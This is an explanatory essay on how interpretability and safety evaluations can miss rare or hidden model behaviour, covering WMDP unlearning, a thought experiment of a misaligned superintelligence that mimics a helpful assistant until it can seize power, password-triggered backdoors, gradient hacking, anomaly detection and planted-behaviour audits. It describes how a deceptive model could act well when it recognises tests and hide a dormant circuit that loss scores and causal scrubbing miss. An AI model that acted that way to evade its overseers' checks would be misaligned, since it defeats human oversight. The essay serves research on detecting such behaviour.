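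In a reasoning model, removing refusal would probably change the score on harmless tasks. The change would reflect damage to mathematics and science, though, and two interventions that removed refusal equally well could again score very differently. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that refusal in these models is less separable from general ability. That may be true, but an imprecise refusal direction could also cause this damage.

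### Unlearning dangerous knowledge

Refusal training stops a model from sharing what it knows. Unlearning is further training intended to make it lose that knowledge. The usual test is *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, written with specialists. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, the questions cover knowledge that comes before, is closely related to or forms part of what an attacker would need. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

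A low score on such a test is more informative than a high one, because a model that lacks the background knowledge probably can't help an attacker, while a model that has it may still be unable to combine the steps. Li and colleagues also held back 122 biology questions too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable substitute.

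The unlearning method CUT trains a model on two kinds of text at once. On text about hazardous subjects, it moves the model's internal activations away from their original values, and on Wikipedia articles, it keeps them close to those values. CUT's developers tested general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects, and with MT-Bench, which scores the quality of conversation.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Zephyr-7B after CUT | Yi-34B | Yi-34B after CUT |
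|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5% | 29.3% | 76.3% | 30.9% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9% | 24.9% | 45.8% | 29.2% |
| MMLU | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 | 7.20 | 7.65 | 7.11 |

After unlearning, both models scored near chance on the hazardous questions and lost 1.5 and 3.9 points on MMLU. Li and colleagues did not apply unlearning to chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

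Li and colleagues also tried three earlier unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B. One of them, LLMU, lowered the biology score by only 6.0 points, but lowered MMLU by 13.3 points and MT-Bench from 7.33 to 1.00. CUT lowered the biology score by 36.2 points and MMLU by 1.5. As with refusal, the general scores reflected how imprecise the intervention was, and LLMU did the most general damage while removing the smallest amount of dangerous knowledge.

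Like the loss, MMLU is an average, so it hides large changes confined to a few subjects. After CUT, Zephyr-7B kept its scores in college biology and college computer science, but its scores fell sharply in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to what Li and colleagues wanted to remove. If two of 57 equally weighted subjects each fell by 30 points, the average would fall by only about one point.

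Average loss would probably have shown even less, at least on Wikipedia text. CUT explicitly keeps the model's activations on Wikipedia articles close to their original values, so an evaluation on Wikipedia, like Delisle and Tan's, should show almost no change in loss when bioweapons knowledge is removed.

Researchers still use WMDP in much the same way. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), a study of a newer unlearning method, pairs WMDP with MMLU and starts from the same Zephyr-7B model. It lists about 3,670 questions across the three subjects, not 4,157, so scores from different years may not be comparable because they may come from different sets of questions.

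### Whether the knowledge stays gone

A model that scores 29% on a hazard test may have lost the knowledge, or may still have it in a form the test doesn't detect. To look for hidden knowledge, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to pick the right answers from the unlearned models' internal activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for inputs that would make Yi-34B output the answers to one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The search succeeded within 50 steps on the original model, but produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps on the unlearned one. Two questions are a very small sample, and neither test shows what happens when someone trains the model further.

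Further training matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, cite studies in which a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, undid existing safeguards. To prevent this, they tried keeping dangerous material out of the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One model saw unfiltered data, and others saw data from which a filter had removed documents related to biological threats. The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a keyword list. One version removed all the flagged documents, about 8.4% of the main training documents. In another version, for the final phase of training, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and removed only those it rated hazardous.

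O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering lowered scores on the biology part of WMDP about as well as the best post-training safeguards did, with no observed decline in unrelated abilities. On these measures, filtering and unlearning look much alike, with a large fall in hazard scores and little change in general scores. But the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards withstood.

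Neither a general score nor a single hazard score would have shown this difference, because both measure the model only as it is when tested. Distinguishing a model that lacks the knowledge from one that has stopped showing it requires a third measurement, of how much training restores the knowledge.

The filter also gives a rough estimate of how common the relevant text is. In the final phase of training, about 9.4% of documents contained enough keywords to be reviewed, and the classifier removed roughly half of these, or 5.0% of all documents. The share in ordinary text is probably lower, because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately over-filtered and the final phase used extra specialist text. Still, text about dual-use biology is far more common than the one token in a million assumed for a refusal about nerve agents. If a filtered model's loss were 0.1 nats higher on 5% of tokens, its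 average loss would rise by 0.005 nats, a thousand times the score of that hypothetical refusal mechanism.

Given enough text, average loss might therefore show that a model lacks knowledge of a broad field, but not whether the missing knowledge was dangerous, because the same 5% includes much ordinary microbiology. The narrow facts that would help someone build a weapon are presumably much rarer, and WMDP deliberately leaves them out.

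O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example in web search results. Post-training safeguards helped with this, so they complement filtering, but no defence they tested withstood further training combined with supplied documents. Tests such as WMDP, which supply no documents with their questions, measure only what the model has memorised.

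## Can a loss score reveal deception?

A loss score can't reveal deception that doesn't appear in the text used to compute it. Refusal has a known trigger, so researchers can test it by writing harmful requests. But a deceptive model may behave well in every situation its developers think to test, then misbehave in one they didn't foresee or couldn't safely create.

Critics make the point with a thought experiment. Let X be a misaligned superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than people that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Let A be the helpful assistant that X pretends to be. X gives the same output as A on every input, except when it has a real chance to seize power. An interpretability researcher proposes the explanation "X does whatever A does" and tests it:

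1. The researcher scores the explanation on ordinary text, which contains no chance to seize power. X and A give every token the same probability.
2. Putting A in place of X therefore leaves the loss unchanged, and the explanation gets a loss recovered of 100%.
3. The developer releases X. Some time later, X meets a real chance to seize power and takes it.

KL divergence would be no better, because it is also zero wherever the outputs match. The 100% score would be reassuring only if the developer released the explanation instead of the model, since users would then be talking to A.

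The argument shows that a perfect score doesn't guarantee safety, but critics who use the argument can still accept that the score is useful for tracking progress in interpretability.

### Why no weighting can help

No weight can bring X's misbehaviour into the score, because the test text contains no examples of it. Misbehaviour by the invented mechanism B is rare in the text but does appear. The usual weight for an input is its frequency in real use divided by its frequency in the test text, and this ratio is undefined when the second frequency is zero.

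A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model to appear only after a trigger. Suppose the trigger is a password of five tokens chosen at random from Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000. Five other random tokens would match it about once in 10²⁷ tries. No realistic sample would include the password, so an auditor who doesn't know it can't find the backdoor by sampling more text.

The essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* describes a similar problem outside interpretability. In its example, someone gets a useful design from a language model, and the design goes into wide use. It can also be turned into a cheap thermonuclear warhead. The model would have said so if asked, but nobody thought to ask. Testing and fixing a product usually reveals only the failures that occur during testing, so this one would go unnoticed until people discovered it themselves.

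Deception is even harder to detect. Researchers could write test inputs that imitate a chance to seize power, but these would raise the frequency above zero only if X mistook the imitation for a real chance. If X recognised the test, it would behave as A would, giving the researchers further but misleading evidence that it was safe.

### Average-case and worst-case claims

A loss score supports an average-case claim, one about how well an explanation does on typical text. "This model will never try to seize power" is a worst-case claim, because a single exception makes it false. Let g(x) be the gap between a model and its explanation on input x. The two claims are then:

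average case: the mean of g(x) over the evaluation distribution is at most ε

worst case: g(x) is at most ε for every input x that the model could receive

The average gap limits how often large gaps can occur if no gap can be negative, as with KL divergence. If the mean KL divergence is 0.001 nats, a gap of 5 nats or more can occur on at most 0.001/5 of tokens, or one in 5,000. A service that generates a billion tokens a day could still produce 200,000 such tokens daily. Lowering the limit to one a day would require a mean of 0.000000005 nats. A change in average loss sets no such limit, because increases on some tokens can cancel decreases on others. Even the KL limit applies only to text like the test text.

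How much this matters depends on the harm. An average is a reasonable guide to a chatbot's occasional rude answers, because the developer can find out about them and correct them, but nobody could correct a successful attempt to seize power afterwards.

### What a near-complete explanation would expose

Defenders of loss-based scores object that "X does whatever A does" is not a real explanation, because A would be an enormous model that nobody understands. To explain nearly all of a language model's loss in terms a person can follow, researchers would have to describe most of what the model knows and how it reasons, which would be a very large achievement.

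This objection works for language but not for tasks that people already know how to do. The explanation "the model adds the two numbers" can account for all of a model's loss on addition problems without anyone having looked inside the model. For such tasks, defenders accept that researchers also need to check the internal steps, for example with causal scrubbing, which replaces a model's internal activations with those from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent, then checks whether the loss changes.

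Even for language, "nearly all" has to mean a very high percentage, since a reconstruction can recover 91% of the loss and still leave the model far worse. *Dmitry's koan*, a LessWrong post, criticizes interpretability researchers for often not stating the precision they are aiming for. The defenders' argument explicitly assumes 99.9%.

The claim that a 99.9% explanation would expose deception is about a tool that doesn't yet exist. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* describes the best result known to Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, which came from a sparse autoencoder that OpenAI trained on GPT-4. It recovered about a tenth of the original model's performance, measured on a scale like effective compute.

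Defenders also argue that a deceptive model would probably reason about its deception on a large share of inputs, not only when it betrays its developers. For instance, it might keep working out what they want to see. An explanation of 99.9% of the loss would then have to include that reasoning, and a person reading the explanation would notice it.

Whether a loss score can reveal deception depends on whether the deceptive reasoning affects ordinary predictions. If X reaches each answer by working out what its developers hope to see, removing that reasoning would ruin its answers to harmless questions and raise its loss on ordinary text. An explanation that left the reasoning out would therefore score badly.

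But X could also answer questions exactly as A does and have a small separate circuit that checks each input for a chance to seize power. On ordinary text the circuit would always output "no" and have no effect on the answer. Removing it would not change the loss, so an explanation could omit it and still score 100%. Causal scrubbing on the same text would probably miss it too, since the method would only swap one "no" for another.

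Defenders can fairly question whether training would produce such a circuit. Training strengthens the parts of a model that lower its loss, so it does not strengthen a circuit that never affects the loss on the training text. Their claim therefore assumes that the model was trained on text of the same kind as the test text. Under this condition, they expect a 99.9% explanation to cover almost everything interesting that the model learned in training.

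They concede two exceptions. The first is behaviour that got into the model some other way, such as a backdoor someone planted or a trait the model protected by influencing its own training, which researchers call gradient hacking. The second, much more common exception is post-training, whose conversations and ratings look quite different from web pages.

The other exception is the remaining 0.1%. For Gemma-7B, 0.1% of the loss gap between the intact model and random guessing is about 0.01 nats per token. A missing mechanism that lowers loss by 5 nats on each token where it acts could be active on one token in 500 and still account for no more than that 0.01. Mechanism B, active on one token in a million, would account for only a two-thousandth of it.

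There is also some disagreement about whether people would recognise deceptive reasoning if they saw it. Optimists compare the model to a person whose thoughts a group of aliens can read. The person doesn't know how the aliens' tools work, and so doesn't know how to hide anything. Sceptics think a superintelligence would be more like an adult whose mind some five-year-olds can read. The adult could think in concepts the children lack, or leave the worst part of a plan vague until the last moment. Neither analogy is evidence, but they show that the defenders' argument works only if people can understand the explanation and the model isn't too much more capable than its readers.

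### Using the explanation to catch anomalies

Some defenders say the percentage only measures how well an explanation fits. In their view, researchers would detect danger by reading the explanation and looking for a part that assesses whether the model could seize power.

Mechanistic anomaly detection, which the Alignment Research Center first proposed, flags outputs that a model produces for unusual reasons, even when the input looks ordinary. Researchers first record how the model normally produces its outputs, but nobody has to understand the resulting explanation. If X's hidden circuit took effect for the first time, the detector should flag the output because something new was driving it. The method judges each input separately, so common text can't dilute a rare event. It also doesn't need examples of the bad behaviour in the reference text, and would work worse if there were any, because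 the behaviour would then look normal.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained detectors on the internal activity of deliberately odd models to flag cases that differed substantially from those in training. They tried many combinations of internal features and scoring rules, but the detectors separated normal from anomalous cases well on only some tasks. Even an unreliable detector could be useful against a failure that happens often, because it would catch some instances for a developer to investigate, but it gives little protection against an attempt to seize power that has to succeed only once.

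### Finding a planted behaviour

Nobody can score a detection method on X, so researchers train unusual behaviour into a model on purpose and check whether someone who doesn't know about it can find it. They call these models model organisms, after the laboratory animals that biologists study. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested 33 of them, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters:

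- 20 had learned false facts from invented documents, for example about how to bake cakes.
- Six had trained on bad medical, sporting or financial advice and behaved badly more generally as a result.
- Six played a game in which they hid a secret word and gave hints about it.
- One had trained on lists of numbers that made it love cats.

Minder and colleagues ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the planted behaviour. For the first five tokens of each sample, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer activations from the organism's, then averaged the differences. They translated the average difference into related words, and also added it to the organism's activations while it answered everyday prompts. When they did this to the cat-loving model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote something about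 a "cozy cat coffee".

AI agents based on GPT-5 then had to work out what each organism had learned. Some agents had these results, while others could only prompt the organism and the original model and compare the replies. Another model graded the agents' answers from 1 to 5. A 2 usually meant that the agent had found the general subject, while a 4 required much more specific details.

| What the agent could use | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
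|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 prompts, no activation results | 39% | 1% |
| Activation results, no further prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Activation results and up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |

Prompting worked best on the word-game models, which talked openly about the game. A model trying to deceive people presumably wouldn't be so open about its deception, so even the 39% may overstate how well prompting would work on it.

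Minder and colleagues also measured how the trace affected loss in three models trained on false facts. They replaced each model's activations along the direction of the trace with those of the original model. Loss on the invented documents rose in all three, so the trace was helping the models predict them. Loss on ordinary text fell in two models and rose slightly in the third, by about as much as when they replaced activations along directions unrelated to the planted facts.

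Someone ranking mechanisms by average pretraining loss would therefore put this trace at the bottom, and in two of the models would conclude that removing it was an improvement. Measuring loss on the invented documents gave the right sign, but an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour doesn't have those documents. However, the trace is a constant bias towards the planted subject, and a different part of the model may store the false fact and affect the loss differently.

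The activation differences on unrelated web pages revealed most of the planted subjects, although the loss on similar text did not. A behaviour that never occurs in a text can still affect how the model processes that text, and measurements other than loss can detect the effect.

Minder and colleagues also describe related earlier work in which auditing agents uncovered a hidden goal that researchers had deliberately given a model. Another method they describe exaggerates the difference between two models' predictions so that a rare, unwanted behaviour appears more often, rather than giving it more weight in an average.

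### Planted behaviours may be too easy to find

The 91% is probably too optimistic for deception that arises on its own, and Minder and colleagues present their results partly as a warning about this. Every document in a narrow training set shares the same subject, so a model can lower its loss by keeping that subject slightly active all the time. They think this is a form of overfitting and the reason the trace is so easy to read.

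Mixing ordinary web text into the training data made the trace much weaker, even with only one ordinary sample for every ten planted ones. With equal amounts of each, no agent reached an average grade above 2. At the one-to-ten ratio, the trace in one of the Llama models fell to the level of the comparison text, but that model also learned the false facts less well. This trade-off was much smaller in the other models, so a model can hold a planted belief fairly firmly with only a faint trace of it.

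Broad chat training left little or no trace that the method could detect. If a model became deceptive during training on many subjects at once, its activations would probably look more like those of the chat-trained models than those of the cake-baking model.

The method also needs an earlier copy of the model to compare with, though not necessarily a recent one. For five of the false-fact organisms, the agents did about as well when Minder and colleagues compared the organism with the base model from before any chat training. But if the deceptive tendency had begun in pretraining, the base model would have it too, and subtracting one model's activations from the other's could cancel out the evidence.

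## Would explaining more of the loss solve the problem?

If an explanation of 90% of the loss can miss a dangerous mechanism, one response is to demand 99%, or 99.9%. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda and colleagues debated how high the bar should be. Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, of the safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted that reverse-engineering models from their parts would become useful. Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, was more hopeful.

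### The 99% standard

The sceptics objected that it is easy to explain a high percentage of the loss. Measured from a mean-ablated baseline, GPT-2 small already achieves most of GPT-4's reduction in loss. An explanation of GPT-4 could therefore score well without covering anything that makes it more capable than GPT-2.

Greenblatt compared GPT-4's loss on web text with that of a very simple predictor based only on how common each token is, or which token tends to follow which. He roughly estimated that an explanation covering less than 98% of the gap leaves a model no better than GPT-3.5. He said he should double-check the figures, and gave about 99% as his working threshold.

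To see how small the margin is, suppose the simple predictor has a loss of 7 nats and GPT-4 has a loss of 2. Explaining 98% leaves a loss of 2.1, and explaining 90% leaves 2.5. On Greenblatt's estimate, GPT-3.5 would have a loss near 2.1, so the 90% explanation would describe a model much weaker than GPT-3.5. He worried that it might cover only abilities that had never been a safety concern. It might instead include some of what is new in GPT-4, but nobody could tell from the score.

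Nanda found the comparison with GPT-3.5 compelling but thought the 99% threshold was unrealistic. He expected models to be a big pile of boring heuristics that interact in messy ways. He also argued that the safety-relevant difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 lies in a few crucial places where only GPT-4 is right, rather than in GPT-4 being 1% better everywhere. More speculatively, he thought this was true of most of the overall difference between them. He cited Michaud and colleagues' finding that larger models have near-zero loss on more tokens, though they studied models much smaller than GPT-3.5.

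An average gap of 0.1 nats could be 0.1 on every token, or 5 nats on one token in 50 and none on the rest. If Nanda is right and the gap is concentrated, an explanation of those few tokens would be valuable even if it did badly elsewhere. But another explanation could miss every one of them and still reach 98%. His reply therefore weakens the case for using a total at all, as well as the case for a 99% threshold.

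*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) describes a similar ambiguity. Two sparse autoencoders can have the same reconstruction error and use equally few features, yet preserve different facts that a simple linear predictor could read from the activations. That result concerns reconstruction error, not loss, but in both cases a single total doesn't show which information was preserved.

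Nanda asked whether the sceptics would prefer a score for how much of the difference in loss between GPT-2 and GPT-4 an explanation accounts for. They answered that this only rescales the old score and leaves open how high it has to be. They thought a task that small models can't do could settle the matter. Greenblatt gave the example of a set of programming problems on which GPT-4 scores 50% and GPT-3.5 scores 20%. An explanation that scored 40% by itself would have to contain something GPT-3.5 lacks. He doubted that anyone could produce one, because so much of the model is involved in writing code.

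They also disagreed about why some performance is missing. Nanda suspected that crude ablations cause part of the gap by giving later layers inputs they never saw in training. The sceptics saw no reason to assume this when the explanation might be wrong. Li and Janson later found that zero ablation overstated a typical component's importance about ninefold on their task, which gives Nanda's view some support. If ablations do cause part of the gap, even a correct explanation might fall short of 99%.

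In the comments, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah wrote that circuit research doesn't reach 99% with meaningfully small circuits, even on single pieces of behaviour. Another commenter, John Wentworth, thought 99% was a sensible everyday standard and suspected that some purposes need many more nines. But he didn't think the explanation had to be complete. If a small set of variables nearly determines some part of the model's computation, a researcher can rule out other influences on that part, which is useful even before anyone understands the rest.

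Nanda agreed that the bar should be very strict for one use of interpretability. Some researchers hope to list every feature in a model to show that none is deceptive, and he thought this would require explaining something like 99.9% of the loss. The sceptics weren't sure that even 100% would be enough, because an explanation might be a huge program whose parts each make sense but could still combine into a deceptive plan that nobody foresaw. In its 2025 interview with Nanda, 80,000 Hours reported that he had since changed his mind about how interpretability would be useful.

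### Effective compute

Greenblatt preferred to measure explanations by effective compute, the training compute that would give a model the same loss as the explanation. Forecasters also use effective compute to measure AI progress. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the compute needed to reach a given next-token loss falls about threefold a year. At that rate, an explanation that keeps 10% of a model's effective compute loses the equivalent of about two years of algorithmic progress.

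The scale is stricter because loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small rise in loss cancels the gain from a lot of training. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, published both numbers for a small model they had split into parts. The third column below shows loss recovered, calculated here relative to random guessing among the model's 50,277 tokens, which has a loss of 10.83.

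| Version of the model | Loss | Loss recovered | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All parts switched on | 2.72 | 99.9% | 82.4% |
| Unneeded parts weakened at random | 2.84 | 98.4% | 26.9% |
| Only parts with some estimated importance | 2.94 | 97.2% | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 96.2% | 8.0% |

A score of 96% corresponds to only 8% of the compute, and even a score of 98.4%, close to Greenblatt's threshold, corresponds to just over a quarter.

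The conversion depends on the curve that researchers use. Bushnaq and colleagues found the point in the model's own training at which its loss was equally high. Others use curves fitted to many separately trained models, which can give a different figure. A damaged large model may also lack quite different abilities from a smaller intact one. Bushnaq has suggested that anyone who degrades a model this way should spend some time talking to it to find out how it is worse.

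Researchers rarely report effective compute. The best-known figure, mentioned earlier, is about 10% for OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes this autoencoder, which has 16 million features and replaced the activations of a single layer. Bushnaq and colleagues, who cite the 10%, knew of no other method with a published figure.

Larger autoencoders might do better, but perhaps not by much. OpenAI's researchers fitted a curve relating reconstruction error to training compute, and it includes a constant of 0.09 that extra compute doesn't reduce. This is an extrapolation and concerns reconstruction error, so it sets no exact limit on the loss.

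Bushnaq guessed that most other autoencoders recover 1% to 10% of the original compute, or less, and said 50% would surprise him for any model that wasn't tiny. He based these estimates on published scaling curves and found most papers' scores hard to convert to this measure.

He also doubted that KL divergence could replace the loss as a measure of damage. The same divergence probably reflects far more damage in GPT-4 than in GPT-2. With 95% of its circuits destroyed, GPT-4 might still get most common predictions roughly right, so its outputs would look much the same. Effective compute partly corrects for this because it measures the damage relative to the compute used to train that model.

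### Testing an explanation with hostile ablations

An explanation can account for all of a model's loss and still be useless, because the model itself would count as such an explanation. A useful explanation has to be simpler than the model, and it should also hold up when researchers try to break it. Bushnaq and colleagues built both requirements into a four-step method called adversarial parameter decomposition. It splits up the model's weights, whereas a sparse autoencoder splits up its activations.

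1. Each weight matrix becomes a sum of simple pieces. A piece reads one direction in the incoming activations and writes one direction in the output. A leftover term holds whatever the pieces miss, so that everything still adds up to the original weights.
2. A second network estimates, for every token, how much each piece matters there. The estimate, *g*, runs from 0, when removing the piece should change nothing, to 1, when the model needs all of it.
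3. Each piece is then multiplied by a number between *g* and 1. A fully needed piece stays on, while an unneeded one can take any strength, including zero. The output should barely change, as measured by KL divergence.
4. An optimiser searches for the combination of strengths that changes the output most, and training reduces the damage from that combination as well as from random ones.

The method tests many combinations because two pieces can cancel each other, so that switching off only one does harm even though switching off both does not. A single test with every unneeded piece off would miss this. Delisle and Tan found the same problem in sparse autoencoders, where removing one feature broke a cancellation and did great damage.

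Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, trained on text from the Pile. They left out the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back, which hold more than half of the parameters. They split the rest into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 ended up in use, with an average of 205 needed per token. They could also edit how the model predicted emoticons by changing the relevant pieces, so the split had some practical use beyond its score.

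The simplified model recovered between 8% and 27% of the pretraining compute, depending on how Bushnaq and colleagues set the strengths of the unneeded pieces. The 82% in the table comes from leaving every piece on, without simplifying the model. The 8% to 27% range compares well with OpenAI's 10%, because Goodfire's method covers nearly all the computation in a model, while OpenAI's autoencoder covered one layer. But GPT-4 is much larger than Goodfire's model, and the researchers warn that the comparison assumes both models were trained about equally efficiently.

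The decomposition withstood only a mild attack. After 20 steps of searching for the worst combination, the KL divergence was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps. After 160 it was 25, which is much worse than random guessing, though removing all the weight matrices gives 67. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness would be desirable, presumably because a long enough search can combine thousands of unneeded pieces to produce an effect that never occurs in the intact model. Still, it is unclear how many steps a trustworthy explanation should withstand.

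This test searches for worst-case ablations by varying which unneeded pieces are on, but it uses ordinary text and doesn't search for unusual prompts. The attack above used one batch of 65,536 tokens, which has about a 6% chance of containing something that occurs once in a million tokens. If the text doesn't contain the trigger for a hidden behaviour, the weights behind that behaviour count as unneeded on every token, and the optimiser can turn them up or down without changing the output.

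Two features of the method could still help with rare mechanisms. The pieces and the leftover always add up to the real weights, so the weights behind a hidden behaviour remain somewhere in the decomposition, even if nobody knows where to look, whereas an autoencoder's reconstruction can omit the mechanism entirely. Rarity also matters less in training than in a ranking. Marking a piece as needed adds a penalty only on the tokens that need it, and wrongly marking it as unneeded does damage only on those same tokens. Averaged over all tokens, the penalty and the damage shrink in proportion to how often the piece is needed, so training should in principle keep a piece worth 5 nats on one token in a million.

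In practice, such a token has to appear often enough in training to be learned from. Bushnaq and colleagues count a piece as in use only if its importance, averaged over all tokens, exceeds one in a million. The hypothetical mechanism B, which starts a refusal on one token in a million, would be exactly at that threshold.

### The case for an average

Defenders of average loss value it partly because nobody chooses the test cases. A researcher who picks the examples can favour ones that suit the explanation, often without meaning to. Average loss on ordinary text weights each kind of case by how often it occurs.

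Induction heads are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text: if B followed A before, they predict B the next time A appears. They do this clearly on repeated random tokens, and researchers have found them in models with up to 13 billion parameters. In the 2023 dialogue, though, the sceptics guessed that replacing such a head with code that does only strict induction would undo just 10–20% of the increase in loss caused by mean-ablating it. Redwood's own experiments gave similar figures. Nanda didn't claim that induction was all these heads did, and expected the share to be higher in small models. Scoring the explanation on hand-picked repetitions would have made it look nearly complete.

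The same problem arises with single neurons. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) describes a 2021 study of the language model BERT, in which researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron and saw a convincing pattern. With a different dataset, the pattern vanished, and the neuron responded most to other kinds of sentence. Researchers have much less room to mislead themselves when they use average loss, though they still choose the text, the baseline and the kind of ablation.

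An average is also useful for tracking a field over time. Greenblatt and Shlegeris wanted a measure of local progress in interpretability research, so that people could tell whether it was heading towards anything useful. Effective compute suits this well. If the next method recovers 50% of a model's compute with equally simple parts, researchers will have explained more of the model, whichever parts they are.

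### The last hundredth of a bit

Some optimists expect a small share of a model's circuits to account for most of its performance. If a fifth of the circuits account for four-fifths of it, understanding that fifth might be enough to catch deception, which they think would require coordination across much of the network. Critics reply that performance is this concentrated only when measured by loss, and that a great deal of important cognition goes into reducing the loss by the last hundredth of a bit.

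A hundredth of a bit is 0.007 nats. In Goodfire's small model, a loss increase of about 0.01 nats was equivalent to losing roughly 18% of the pretraining compute, so the last hundredth of a bit probably took about a tenth of that compute. This estimate is rough because both losses are rounded to two decimals. Nearly 1,400 mechanisms like B would together account for the same 0.007 nats, and each determines whether the model refuses or complies on one token in a million.

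Hendrycks and Hiscott argue more broadly against explanations that a person can hold in mind. They think a paragraph is unlikely to capture the behaviour of a leading model, whose weights take up terabytes. Much of the model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule gets right. Compressing the model into a few main features would first discard those edge cases, which are often where the risks arise.

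This explains how an explanation could account for most of the loss and still miss the cases that matter. It is less convincing as an argument against all detailed explanations. Goodfire's decomposition keeps about 10,000 pieces, rather than reducing the model to a paragraph, and tries to make the set used for each token small enough to read. It is unknown whether that can work for a model thousands of times larger, but the disappointing results that Hendrycks and Hiscott list come mostly from other methods. They prefer to study patterns across many neurons, and researchers would also have to show that this approach handles rare cases.

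### A higher total, the same ranking

Effective compute better reflects how poor a 96% score probably is, but it ranks mechanisms in the same order as average loss does, because a larger rise in loss always converts to a larger fall in effective compute. Suppose Goodfire's model contained mechanisms A and B, the invented examples from earlier. Removing A, which helps slightly with commas on a fifth of all tokens, raises the loss by 0.01 nats and would reduce effective compute by about 18%. Removing B would reduce it by about 0.009%, so A would still score about 2,000 times as high.

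KL divergence doesn't depend on the loss alone, so using it can change the order. But it is usually averaged over tokens too, so an effect on one token in a million is still divided by a million. Letting an optimiser choose the ablations, as Goodfire does, doesn't remove this averaging.

Explaining a larger share of the loss does require researchers to explain rarer skills. Suppose a model has learned a billion separate skills whose frequencies follow the power law of Michaud and colleagues, for which the evidence is thin. The most common 1% of skills would account for about 90% of the model's reduction in loss. Reaching 99% would take more than half of the skills, and 99.9% would take about 94%.

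In that imaginary model, a skill used on one token in a million would be about the 33,000th most common, so researchers who worked strictly from the most common skill to the least would reach it long before their score reached 90%. But they don't have to work in that order, and they couldn't tell from a score of 90% or even 99% whether they had skipped it.

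## Do sparse autoencoders miss rare concepts?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) miss many rare concepts, again because of an average. An SAE rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, and its training minimises an average loss. The scores discussed so far are averages that researchers compute after they have an explanation. Because SAEs use an average during training, a rare concept can drop out before anyone scores or ranks anything.

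### What the training rewards

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model from Anthropic. The training minimised

loss = average over tokens of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖ ]

Here x is the model's activation at one token, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, fᵢ(x) is how strongly feature i is active, and dᵢ is the direction that feature i adds to the reconstruction. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term penalizes each active feature in proportion to its strength, and λ sets the size of the penalty. This keeps the number of active features small enough for a person to read. The tokens came from a mixture of text very similar to Sonnet's pretraining data.

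Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out which features such an objective favours in a simple case. Suppose every concept is either present or absent on a token. If the SAE has no feature for a concept, the concept adds 1 to the loss on each token where it occurs. If the SAE has a feature for it, the concept adds only the charge, λ. For a concept that occurs on a share p of tokens, having a feature lowers the average loss by

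p × (1 − λ)

An SAE with N features minimizes its training loss by using them for the N most common concepts. Each feature lowers the average loss by its concept's frequency times the feature's effect when the concept appears. The same product of frequency and effect put mechanism B, the invented refusal mechanism, at the bottom of the ranking. With λ at 0.1, a feature for a concept on one token in a thousand lowers the average loss by 0.0009, and a feature for a concept on one token in a million lowers it by 0.0000009.

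Learning a feature for a concept lowers the loss however rare the concept is, so the sparsity penalty alone doesn't exclude rare concepts. SAEs miss them because the dictionary has a limited number of features and because an SAE has to see a concept several times in training to learn it. The objective also measures error as the squared distance between activations, which doesn't account for how the error affects what the model does next. Learning a concept that shifts the activations only slightly would therefore barely reduce the loss, even if the model's refusal depended on that shift.

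### How common a concept has to be

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues searched their largest SAE, which had 34 million features, and found a feature for only about 60% of the boroughs. To search for a concept, they gave the model a short prompt naming it and took the five features most active on the last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of each feature, and a human rater judged whether any explanation specifically picked out the concept.

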